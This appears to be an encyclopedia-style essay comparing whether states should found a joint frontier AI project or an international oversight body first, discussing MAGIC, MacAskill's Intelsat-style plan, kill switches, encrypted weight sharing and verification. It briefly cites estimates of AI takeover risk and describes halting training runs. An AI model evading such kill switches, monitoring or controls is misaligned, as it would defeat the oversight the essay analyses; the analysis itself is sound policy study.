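# Joint AI Development or International Oversight First: The Dispute over Order

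## The two orders and what the choice between them affects

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules and institutions through which states try to manage a technology whose risks cross borders. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. No government can control how carefully its rivals proceed, and a developer that slows down for safety may fall behind one that does not. The main proposals for dealing with this problem are institutions for joint AI development and institutions for international oversight, and their supporters disagree about which should come first.

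A joint project is an organisation that several states own or direct and that develops frontier AI itself. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. An oversight body is an international organisation that sets standards for AI development and checks compliance, but does not develop AI itself. Its usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treats the two as separate institutions. Its designs include a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would promote access to cutting-edge systems, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards and possibly monitor whether states and companies meet them.

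States could found both a joint AI project and an international oversight body. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a shared facility for frontier training and a verification agency that would supervise the release of the facility's models. States considering both institutions have to decide which to build first.

In the joint-first order, states start the joint project before there is any general regime of rules and verification, the means by which one party confirms that another is keeping an agreed rule. For example, the United States, Japan and six European countries might pool their chips and staff in one laboratory, train models there for three years, and then open talks with China and India about worldwide rules. In the oversight-first order, rules and verification are in force before any joint project starts. The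 same ten states, including China and India, would first agree a ceiling on frontier training runs, which train models at or beyond the scale of the most capable existing ones. Inspectors would go into every large data centre. The states would discuss a common laboratory only after this system had worked for some years, and they might conclude that they did not need one. Campaigners for "red lines", or binding prohibitions on the most dangerous AI systems and uses, generally favour the oversight-first order.

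OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) is an early statement of both ideas. In this short post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company, used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. They wrote that the leading developers needed some coordination, and suggested two options. Major governments could "set up a project that many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also thought the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment and levels of security.

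Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not say which should come first. The word "eventually" suggests that they expected the agency later. But they wanted a similar organisation to back the yearly limit on capability, so anyone who chose the limit over the government project would need the agency early. As steps towards the agency, they suggested that companies voluntarily adopt parts of what it might one day require and that individual countries then implement them.

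### Why the order matters

The order of the two institutions is a separate issue from their merits. Someone who thinks a joint laboratory is the best place to build advanced AI may still want inspections to begin before it opens. Others may see worldwide inspection as the real goal but believe that only a joint laboratory would induce states to accept it. Order matters because the first institution changes the circumstances in which states negotiate the second.

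The order most plainly affects membership. A joint laboratory needs money, chips, scientists and considerable trust among its owners, so its founders will probably be a small group of friendly states. A system of international rules does little good if a capable state stays outside it, so its founders have to include rivals. If the laboratory comes first, its members will already have habits of working together, and interests to protect, when they negotiate the rules with everyone else.

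The order also affects who holds the technology. Under joint-first, the members acquire models and know-how before any general rules apply to them. Under oversight-first, the existing developers keep what they have, and the rules limit what they do next. A mistake about who gets the technology is hard to reverse, because anyone with access to a trained model's weights, the long list of numbers it consists of, can copy them. Amending or leaving a treaty would not recover the copies.

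The order also affects what negotiators can offer in return for consent to inspections. Economists call a gain that members can withhold from non-members a club benefit, and access to the joint project's models is the obvious example. A project that gives every founder full access on the first day can no longer use that access to win the founders' consent, though it can still use it with states that want to join later. Negotiators who begin with oversight have no such models to offer and must find another inducement. The Future of Life Institute would use chips, allowing only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices to accumulate large amounts of computing power. This looks to me like a real club benefit, but it lasts only as long as the countries that make advanced chips are willing to withhold them.

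A state weighs any such offer against its outside option, which is what it can expect if it stays out or the talks fail. A joint project that pulls further ahead each year makes staying out less attractive, so a state that refused the founders' terms at the start might accept them later. It might instead conclude that the founders are trying to win a race, and fund its own programme. Which reaction is more likely is not clear from the definitions alone.

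The dispute is about three questions, and the most immediate is which order gives states more reason to join. Those who want joint development first argue that a share in valuable technology will attract states that would never sign a list of prohibitions alone. Those who want oversight first reply that states will accept limits more readily when their rivals accept the same ones and no state has to give up its lead.

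Both camps also claim their preferred order would reduce proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capability to more actors through sharing, theft, imitation or independent development. Supporters of joint-first say one well-guarded project leaves fewer places to steal from and fewer competitors cutting corners. Their opponents say pooling gives more parties access to the most sensitive knowledge before anyone has tested the safeguards.

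The order also affects bargaining power. Supporters of starting with a joint project expect that a coalition with a clear lead could demand safety conditions from every later entrant. Those who want rules first think states should agree on them before any bloc has such a lead, because a leading bloc can write rules for others and exempt itself.

Some supporters of a joint project worry enough about theft to set an order for the project's own steps. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian effort, and listed the "order of operations" among the choices the proposal leaves open. In his preferred version, a small but growing coalition first develops highly secure chips and data centres. It then works on safety research and agrees a plan for scaling AI well beyond human intelligence,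 and only then pools its work on capabilities. Finally, it distributes distilled versions of the result, which are smaller models that reproduce much of what the large one can do. Brundage puts security first because he expects that thieves, some of them reckless, would otherwise take whatever the project had just achieved. The steps overlap somewhat, since he would start negotiating some legal and commercial details of the later pooling early on. His plan is still joint-first because it does not wait for general rules, but it accepts the oversight-first camp's point that pooling capabilities before the safeguards are ready could make matters worse.

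### The meanings of "CERN for AI"

Much of this debate uses the label "CERN for AI", which causes a good deal of confusion. According to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first raised the idea publicly at the city's AI for Good summit in 2017. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. They include a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute for testing models, a plan to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint effort to build frontier models. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body, and sorts the proposals into five concepts. For the question of order, the important distinction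 is between three uses of the label: a merger of frontier developers, a new public laboratory, and a safety research centre.

A merger is the most demanding form of joint development. Frontier companies would pause their separate work and continue it, if at all, inside a common facility. Supporters count on the consolidation of frontier development in one or a few shared facilities to let members see it and stop it. That requires an exclusivity clause, in which members promise that no frontier training takes place outside the joint project. The MAGIC proposal, for example, would pair a single guarded facility with a worldwide ban on large training runs elsewhere.

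An exclusivity clause creates a difficulty for the joint-first order, because a merger that relies on one needs some verification from its first day, at least among its members. Members who promise to train nothing outside the project will want to know whether the others are keeping the promise, and that means checking each other's data centres.

Brundage describes a looser arrangement that relies on one project having a large lead. He argues that the project could then take its time over safety, and a small rival that ignored safety altogether still could not catch up. He does not make the project conditional on a pause, and he leaves open how far it would replace existing developers. The lead would not give members the power to stop work elsewhere. Because it would also have to last, he considers dividing knowledge of the project's algorithms among its staff, so that a single leaker or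 defector could reveal only part of it.

A new publicly funded laboratory is a different proposal, and the one with the most political support in Europe. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers a blueprint for an institution that would bring together leading researchers to build AI that people can trust. Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, at the same think tank, urged the European Union to pool its resources and talent to develop "world-class, trustworthy AI models". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also drew the comparison with CERN at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but she was referring to "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a Commission spokeswoman said that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference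 to CERN was symbolic. Switzerland, where CERN is based, might therefore have no part in it. The Swiss have their own candidate for a "CERN for AI", ICAIN, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a decentralised international network for sharing computing power, data and talent.

These schemes may be good industrial or science policy, but they do not consolidate anything, because the existing companies keep operating as before. A public laboratory that trails those companies has little influence over them, and one that catches up adds another frontier developer to the race.

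The safety research centre would study advanced models without competing to build them. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, examined this version after the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Such a centre would need its own computing facilities and privileged access to companies' models and training data. It could produce things that profit-driven companies may undersupply, such as benchmarks and auditing tools, and its intergovernmental status might protect it from political pressure. But Chatham House judged it unlikely to control the most capable systems, so it would depend on what commercial laboratories chose to share. Even this kind of centre raises the problem of proliferation, because its evaluators might need to copy a model to study it, and the copy could spread before anyone had tested the model adequately.

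Arguments for an international research centre can be mistaken for arguments for joint-first. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* calls for an international research body before regulation, but the body would study the risks of AI. Such a body neither develops frontier models nor checks whether others are following a rule, so states could found one before, during or after either order without settling the dispute.

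Only the merger, then, offers control through consolidation, and CERN is not a precedent for that. CERN built accelerators that its members could not have built separately, and it has concentrated on fundamental science rather than standards. It has never had, or needed, authority over physicists who work elsewhere.

### What evidence there is

No group of states has yet tried either order for AI. In 2024, Chatham House reported that several countries had set up national AI safety institutes and some of these had signed bilateral agreements, but no single global institution coordinated the work. A more recent venture, Project Tapestry, comes closer to a joint project. According to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*, about 30 researchers and institutional representatives met in Paris in May 2026 to plan a network that would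 pool computing power, data and talent. The participants include institutions from Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Because it is a coalition of research organisations with no exclusivity clause and no inspectors, even its success would provide little evidence about whether states can control AI by owning it together.

The evidence on order is therefore indirect. Formal models can show when a state gains by joining an agreement and how a lead changes the bargain, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows. Governments have faced a similar choice in a few cases, including the 1946 attempt to place atomic energy under international ownership and the later partnerships in satellites and the space station. Other evidence includes technical work on verification, cost estimates for large AI facilities, the agreements governments have reached so far, and statistical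 studies of what happened when states shared sensitive technology. The nuclear evidence is the richest but needs the most care, because a bomb programme requires scarce, hard-to-make material that inspectors can weigh and count, whereas a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original.

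## Proposals that begin with a joint project

Supporters of the joint-first order think states can control frontier AI by developing it in an organisation that they direct together. Two proposals describe such an organisation in unusual detail. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world permitted to build advanced AI. "Intelsat for AGI", proposed by the philosopher William MacAskill, would be a coalition led by the United States, whose members would stop frontier training elsewhere and cut off trade in AI with outsiders who continued it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the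 transition to such systems.

### How consolidation would give members control

The argument starts with the fact that chips and skilled people are spread across competing companies. Brundage points out that the best security engineer in the world helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced models. Each frontier company has much less than half of the relevant computing power. Companies are fairly often surprised by what a competitor publishes, which suggests that each knows things the others do not. A project that pooled their chips, staff and knowledge could train a more capable model than any one company could, and protect it better.

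Pooling development in a shared facility would also let staff from the member states follow a training run from its first day. Outside auditors often examine a model only after training. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) argues that this is too late, because a system could improve rapidly during training and become dangerous before anyone had examined it. The paper calls for constant oversight of each run and the means to abort it partway through.

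Observing a training run does little for a government that cannot stop it, so the members also need a share in the decision to stop. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a joint project that moves forward in phases and can pause if any participating country has serious concerns about the next phase. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, would add a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, alerting officials and halting a training run or withdrawing a model. He wants regulators to practise using it. In one of his drills, a government would ask OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes to test the procedure.

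The members will be reluctant to stop, however, if a rival can overtake them while they wait. MAGIC would make rivals illegal. Miotti argues in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* that without competitive pressure, the consortium could give safety and security the attention they need. Brundage and MacAskill rely more on a large lead. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, especially once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, because the project could then put a great many of them to work on safety. Brundage accepts that the number and competence of the developers outside the project limit how long it can slow down.

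To get a decisive lead, the project also has to go faster at first. MacAskill would have it pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in return for more control over when development stops and starts. The trade-off is worthwhile only if the members do slow down when the time comes. If they disagree about the danger, or if a rival is closer than they thought, they will have accelerated the technology without any benefit.

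### MAGIC

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have a monopoly on training any model with more than a set amount of computation. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out during training. All signatories would ban larger runs on their own territory and enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which rent out the chips most developers use and already track the size of customers' training runs for business reasons. Later, the signatories would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also refuse to export chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that had not signed or did not comply.

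Miotti's version has two thresholds for computation. Only MAGIC could go above the higher one. Between the two, a company would have to give a regulator positive evidence that its system was safe before building it. Below the lower one, nothing would change. The consortium would adjust the thresholds as new techniques got more capability from the same computation.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, rather than try to build the most powerful model as soon as possible. Its researchers would look for designs they could prove safe and move to more capable models only if they succeeded. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The facility would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo strict background checks. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible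 site, partly for its good relations with both the United States and China.

One proposal is to have many states join a moratorium but few take part in the most sensitive research, on the grounds that wide membership conflicts with security. Members excluded from that research would still get a share of the benefits, starting with scientific results such as medical discoveries, which cost little to share with one more country.

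A state with no frontier developer would find this offer attractive, since it would give up almost nothing and gain some influence over a technology that others are building anyway. The United States, however, would have to close down the most valuable part of a leading industry. The hardest question about MAGIC is what would persuade it to do so, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address the political feasibility of the moratorium or the laws needed to enforce it. Miotti mentions export controls, sanctions and access to the consortium's expertise as inducements to join. These could work on a country that buys its chips abroad, but it is harder to see how they would work on the United States, which designs them.

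MAGIC is also less clearly joint-first than its reputation suggests. In their conclusion, Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national moratoria on their own, which would then form the basis for a treaty and the consortium. In Miotti's timetable, one major country caps training runs and builds a national kill switch, then drafts a treaty and presents it at a summit six months after the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Most of the major AI powers sign within a year of that first summit. This plan puts the prohibition before the laboratory, though no such treaty followed. *A Narrow Path*, a plan Miotti has also promoted, gives a more explicit order. States first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then set up a stable system of international oversight, and only after that work on the scientific foundations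 for transformative AI under human control. Miotti discusses the plan in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

Some people who support a cap on computation object to exempting any laboratory from it. They argue that the cap exists because nobody, including an international organisation, knows how to build AI safely above a certain level. If the cap is low enough to leave a safety margin, governments will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is so high that nobody can be sure what lies above it, MAGIC should not exceed it either. They also think an exemption weakens the public case for the cap, because a ban that applies to everyone is easier to defend than one with an exception for a single laboratory.

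The objection is serious, and Miotti partly supports it by writing that AI experts do not know, in practice, how to show that a system is safe. The best answer is that MAGIC would stay at existing levels of capability until someone found out. How well that answers the objection depends on why one expects an accident. If the main cause is haste, a single laboratory without competitors is much safer than several companies racing each other. If the main cause is that the technical problem has no known solution, a careful laboratory could fail in the same way as a careless one, and its safety would depend on its members' willingness to leave an expensive facility idle for years. The objection applies more strongly to MacAskill's plan than to MAGIC, because his project would train larger models from early on and eventually build superintelligence.

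### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill published his plan in January 2026 as work in progress, from research he did not intend to continue. Since the first draft, he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the safety problem. He models the project on Intelsat, which set up the global satellite communications network and, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, gave its member states votes based on how much they used the system.

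The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries meaningful influence over a few decisions and let the United States run everything else. MacAskill expects this to make the project easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later, though Taiwan and China could both buy in as ordinary members. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that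 it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

Ideally, the eight smaller founders would form a coalition before approaching the United States, to improve their bargaining position. They could offer money, talent and guaranteed priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, or start a rival project along the lines of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely now. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AI was about to start improving itself very quickly, because each would then fear losing all its power to whoever reached that point first. The smaller founders also have reason to join because, if the United States builds AGI alone, they will have little control over it and perhaps little share in its benefits.

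The members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in the Forethought appendix is closer to a licensing system. A member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold, if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the training did not give the model the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. MacAskill singles out that ability because it could set off very rapid progress. The project would contract its own work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

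Several features are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres, although MacAskill does not specify whether one government could use them alone. The project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

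He suggests splitting the key to the encrypted weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose the key is a number, S. The project picks a random polynomial f(x) of degree five with f(0) = S, and gives each founder the value of f at a different point. Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders can recover f(0) and unlock the weights. With five points, every possible value of S remains equally likely, so five founders acting together learn nothing about it.

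This protects a stored copy of the model, but chips need the weights in usable form to run it, so whoever controls the building may be able to extract them at that point. Some chips have protected areas that make extraction harder, but when Brundage wrote his essay those areas were too small to hold a full-sized model. MacAskill proposes the splitting only if it is technically feasible.

He also doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he offers a milder arrangement in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. This would protect the smaller founders less. If each founder owned the chips on its territory, the smaller founders could destroy half of the project's computing power, leaving the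 United States with the other half.

A country that stays out of the project can still be "in good standing" if it has not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission and has not attacked a member, by cyberattack or otherwise. It could then buy access to the models that the project released and trade in products developed with AI. It would also receive a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that are not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Full members would also have a say in the project's decisions, profits in proportion to their investment, and the right to buy frontier chips.

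These incentives are much better developed than MAGIC's. A country that stays out is put at a disadvantage but also receives a reward, which continues only while it behaves. The treaty would be temporary, though, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The founders might therefore renegotiate with everyone else when their advantage was greatest.

### What the votes would decide

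Under MacAskill's proposal, votes in the project would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. The United States would own 52%, and the eight other founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, half of it split equally among them and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

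Most decisions need a simple majority, but major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the models, deciding when to deploy a model or release its weights, setting limits on the goals given to the AI, and ruling on whether a country is in good standing.

Suppose first that every share carries a vote. The United States, with 52%, can then pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision. For a major decision it needs another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders together have 15, so if all nine agree, they reach 67% and win by a third of a point, even if the rest of the world votes against them. The eight average just under 1.9% each, so if one of that size voted against, the total would fall to about 65%, and the United States would need votes from the later members or the countries in good standing.

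In the main text, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. The United States would need at least five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a major decision however few shares they had. This is the strongest protection for the smaller founders, but it is missing from the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Without it, the eight smaller founders could not block a major decision unless other shareholders contributed more than 18 further percentage points.

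The draft treaty also does not specify how to count shares that carry no vote. If companies buy some of the 23%, the project could treat their votes as uncast, leaving the United States at 52% and still in need of partners. Or it could count only voting shares, which would raise every country's percentage. MacAskill does not say which he intends. Under the second method, the United States would reach the two-thirds needed to take major decisions alone once companies held 22 points, because it would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, it would have 52 of 77, or 67.5%. The United States could also hold two-thirds on the opening day, before anyone had bought a share, if the project counted only the equity it had already issued.

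It is also unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. MacAskill lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive, which suggests that the reserved shares might pay a profit without carrying a vote. The table gives the American share under each reading, assuming that the project counts only voting shares.

| Shares that carry votes | Votes in total | US share | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
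|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 of the other 48 |
| All except the 10 reserved for good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 of the other 38 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Under the last two readings of the draft treaty, the United States could release the weights or declare a country in bad standing without any other country's vote. It could also amend the treaty, which is also a major decision, and remove any remaining limits. The condition about founding members would prevent all of this, and the smaller founders would be unwise to sign without it. MacAskill expects this early draft to be wrong in its details, and a few sentences would close these gaps. But the gaps affect the few decisions on which other countries are supposed to have a real say.

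### How much verification a joint project needs

Both plans depend on an exclusivity clause, so members need some way to check on one another. Working in a shared facility would not reveal a training run in an undeclared data centre. Brundage warns that a country with a secret project could use its votes to slow the joint one down and gain time to catch up. It would be abusing the shared power to stop development, which is one of the main attractions of consolidation.

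Hausenloy and colleagues accept that some checking is necessary and make the signatories responsible for "mutual verification" of the ban. They compare this to proposals for an IAEA for AI, whose inspectors might need physical access to data centres. They also write that no new domestic monitoring would be necessary, since cloud companies already know how large their customers' runs are. That is reasonable if a government wants to catch a company, but it does not help if the government itself is cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this case, in which a state's chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all work together to deceive the verifier. Most of the technical problems it lists had received little or no work as of early 2025.

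MacAskill's plan needs at least two kinds of check. The first confirms that countries in good standing have "verifiably" not trained a model above the threshold. The second confirms that a member's licensed run does not teach a model to automate AI research. The second is probably harder because it requires judging what a model will be able to do, while the first only requires estimating how much computation went into training it. MacAskill is uncertain whether a project could limit only the most dangerous capabilities in this way.

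*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, including a group for detecting projects that a state runs in secret while an agreement is in force. Such tools might be useful even for a purely national project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a separate verification project in one of its national laboratories, to keep open the option of leaving a race to AGI and pursuing an international agreement to delay it.

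A joint-first plan that promises control therefore includes a small oversight system that has to work from the day the exclusivity clause takes effect, which weakens the claim that states could build the laboratory first and leave verification until later. The two orders still differ in how much checking they require. Nine friendly governments, some of which already share intelligence, have far fewer places to inspect than a worldwide system would, and they begin with more trust.

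Supporters can also reply that founders who control the supply of chips need less verification. A country that cannot obtain enough advanced chips cannot carry out a frontier training run, whatever it has promised. The founders in MacAskill's plan are well placed to control that supply. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of a machine essential for making the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that the suppliers might guarantee to sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project.

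This reply is convincing for many countries, at least for some years. It is weaker for China, which, as Brundage notes, is rapidly building its own supply chain and might compete more directly within several years. The reply also depends on Taiwan, whose manufacturer TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and which MacAskill leaves outside the founding group. He would need a commitment from Taiwan not to supply countries in bad standing. Countries would also keep the chips they already have when exports stop. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. The consortium would have to keep lowering its threshold, and smaller training runs are harder to find.

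Chip controls are least effective against the project's own members, who already have the chips. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would be the member most able to cheat, because it has the leading companies and half of the project's data centres. Its partners could threaten to cut off new equipment, but a secret training run might finish before the cutoff did any harm. They would need inspectors in American data centres, or something equally intrusive, which is a lot to ask of a government that may not even accept the kill switches.

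Brundage expects members to monitor countries outside the project with the surveillance and espionage they already use, since early on there may be no international law against frontier development elsewhere. This avoids a difficult negotiation, but members would have only an estimate of what their rivals are doing and would have no right to stop them. How slowly the project could safely go would then depend on how accurate that estimate was.

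Brundage, who leaves the order of steps open, suggests that a joint project could start gradually instead of pooling everything at once. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Participants could also sign commitments that take effect only when enough others have joined, so that nobody takes a large risk alone. A government could schedule inspections at any point in this sequence, and it would have good reason to schedule some early, since each participant has to know that the others have contributed what they promised before it raises its own share.

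## Proposals that begin with rules and verification

Unlike Brundage and MacAskill, supporters of putting oversight first worry less about how chips and talent are spread among competing developers than about the many known precautions that nobody requires those developers to take.

### Red lines first, then an agency

The fullest direct argument for this order is "The CERN for AI is a distraction", a mid-2026 post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. It appeared in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, his running notes on the web forum LessWrong. Segerie thinks governments might fund a joint public laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, but that it would do little for safety. He thinks a joint project that combined a pause with a merger of the leading developers would help a great deal, but is unlikely to happen. He suspects that people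 talk about CERN because building something together sounds better than a ban. In his view, anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few years should ask for limits directly.

His premise, which he defends at length in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), is that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. One of his examples is DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. The American government's AI Action Plan mentions the measure, but no law requires it. Another example is a rating of AI companies' risk management by the non-profit SaferAI. The best company scores 35%, but it could reach 59% without any new research by adopting every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry.

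Segerie also cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on as it is and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one person's guesses about the risk with and without an agreement, so they are not evidence that the agreement must come before a joint project.

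The premise that political will is scarce does not favour oversight-first as clearly as Segerie suggests, because a binding treaty that includes rivals probably needs more political will than a laboratory shared by friendly governments. He answers that a laboratory would use up the little will there is without reducing the danger. That is a good argument against a public laboratory that trails the companies, but it is weaker against MacAskill's plan, because a coalition with a large lead and control of the chip supply might change what other states will accept.

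Segerie proposes that states first agree on binding red lines and then create a body like the IAEA to issue standards and carry out inspections. Without an independent authority, he argues, states would not trust one another to respect the lines. He thinks the idea already has momentum. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies agreed to define thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. At the 2026 AI summit in Delhi, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for something like the IAEA, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for red lines with enforcement. Segerie has since pointed to a call to keep AI under human control, which Finland co-initiated and 22 countries signed.

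It is less clear what the lines would be. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie announced in September 2025, named no specific prohibition. More than 200 prominent supporters urged governments to reach a consensus by the end of 2026, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that everyone wants a clear line and that the whole difficulty is deciding where to draw it. He argued that existing systems had already crossed one proposed line, the UN Secretary-General's demand that AI never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons, if it was read literally. Segerie replied that the wording had to come from negotiations and that including a specific line would probably have killed the call. Even the core team had been unsure which wordings would do more good than harm.

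This vagueness matters because inspectors need a rule they can check. The organisers' examples include bans on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, on social scoring, and on systems that pass themselves off as human. An inspector who measured computation in a data centre would learn almost nothing about whether a state was keeping to any of these bans. A ceiling on frontier training runs is easier to check that way, but the leading countries would have to give up much more. In later comments, Segerie leaned towards the simpler rule, writing that a pause based on computing power looked far easier to enforce than a body ruling on whether each company complies, and that he would not rely entirely on a brand-new international body.

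He would, however, be happy to support a credible plan to pause development and bring Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project. He does not expect this to happen, because he thinks the heads of these companies have too much ego. He thinks even Mistral, a French developer well behind the frontier, would resist joining. His objection to a project like MAGIC is therefore mainly about feasibility. The version he would accept would, like MAGIC, need verification from its first day.

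Miotti, one of MAGIC's three proposers, has moved towards the oversight-first order. In *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, he compared MAGIC's monopoly to the way governments either ban the engineering of lethal pathogens or confine it to very secure laboratories. *A Narrow Path*, which he and three co-authors published in October 2024, would have national governments enforce its initial ban on superintelligence. Its joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would come only in the second phase, alongside an international commission to set and monitor the rules.

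The laboratory therefore comes after the national bans but does not wait for a finished international system. This order differs only slightly from the earlier proposal, since MAGIC might also have come after national moratoria. But the laboratory was the centre of the proposal in 2023, and by 2024 it was one of several institutions that a treaty would create.

### How well the precedents fit

Segerie argues that, in practice, international governance begins with an agreement and an institution follows. He cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the IAEA, the treaties protecting the ozone layer, and the European Union's AI Act. He also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of pairing rules with verification. The dates of these agreements and institutions only partly support his claim about their order.

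| Subject | Agreement on the rule | Body that oversees it | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | NPT opened for signature in 1968, in force 1970 | IAEA, founded 1957 | The body, by 11 years |
| Ozone layer | Vienna Convention 1985; Montreal Protocol 1987, in force 1989 | Compliance committee, 1990 | The agreement |
| Chemical weapons | Convention opened for signature in 1993, in force 1997 | Inspectorate, 1997 | Neither: one treaty created both |
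| AI in the EU | Political deal in December 2023, law in force August 2024 | AI Office, early 2024 | The deal, but not the law |

The nuclear case reverses his order. Afina and Lewis (2023) recount in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and that its founders asked it to promote nuclear energy as well as to guard against military use. In its first decade, it inspected only the particular facilities and supplies that states had placed under its safeguards. The NPT then greatly expanded its job by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. States thus began with an agency that had a narrow mandate and benefits to offer, and they agreed on the general prohibition later. This history gives some support to the view that benefits should come before bans, but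 it is not a precedent for putting joint development first, because the IAEA did not develop nuclear weapons for its members.

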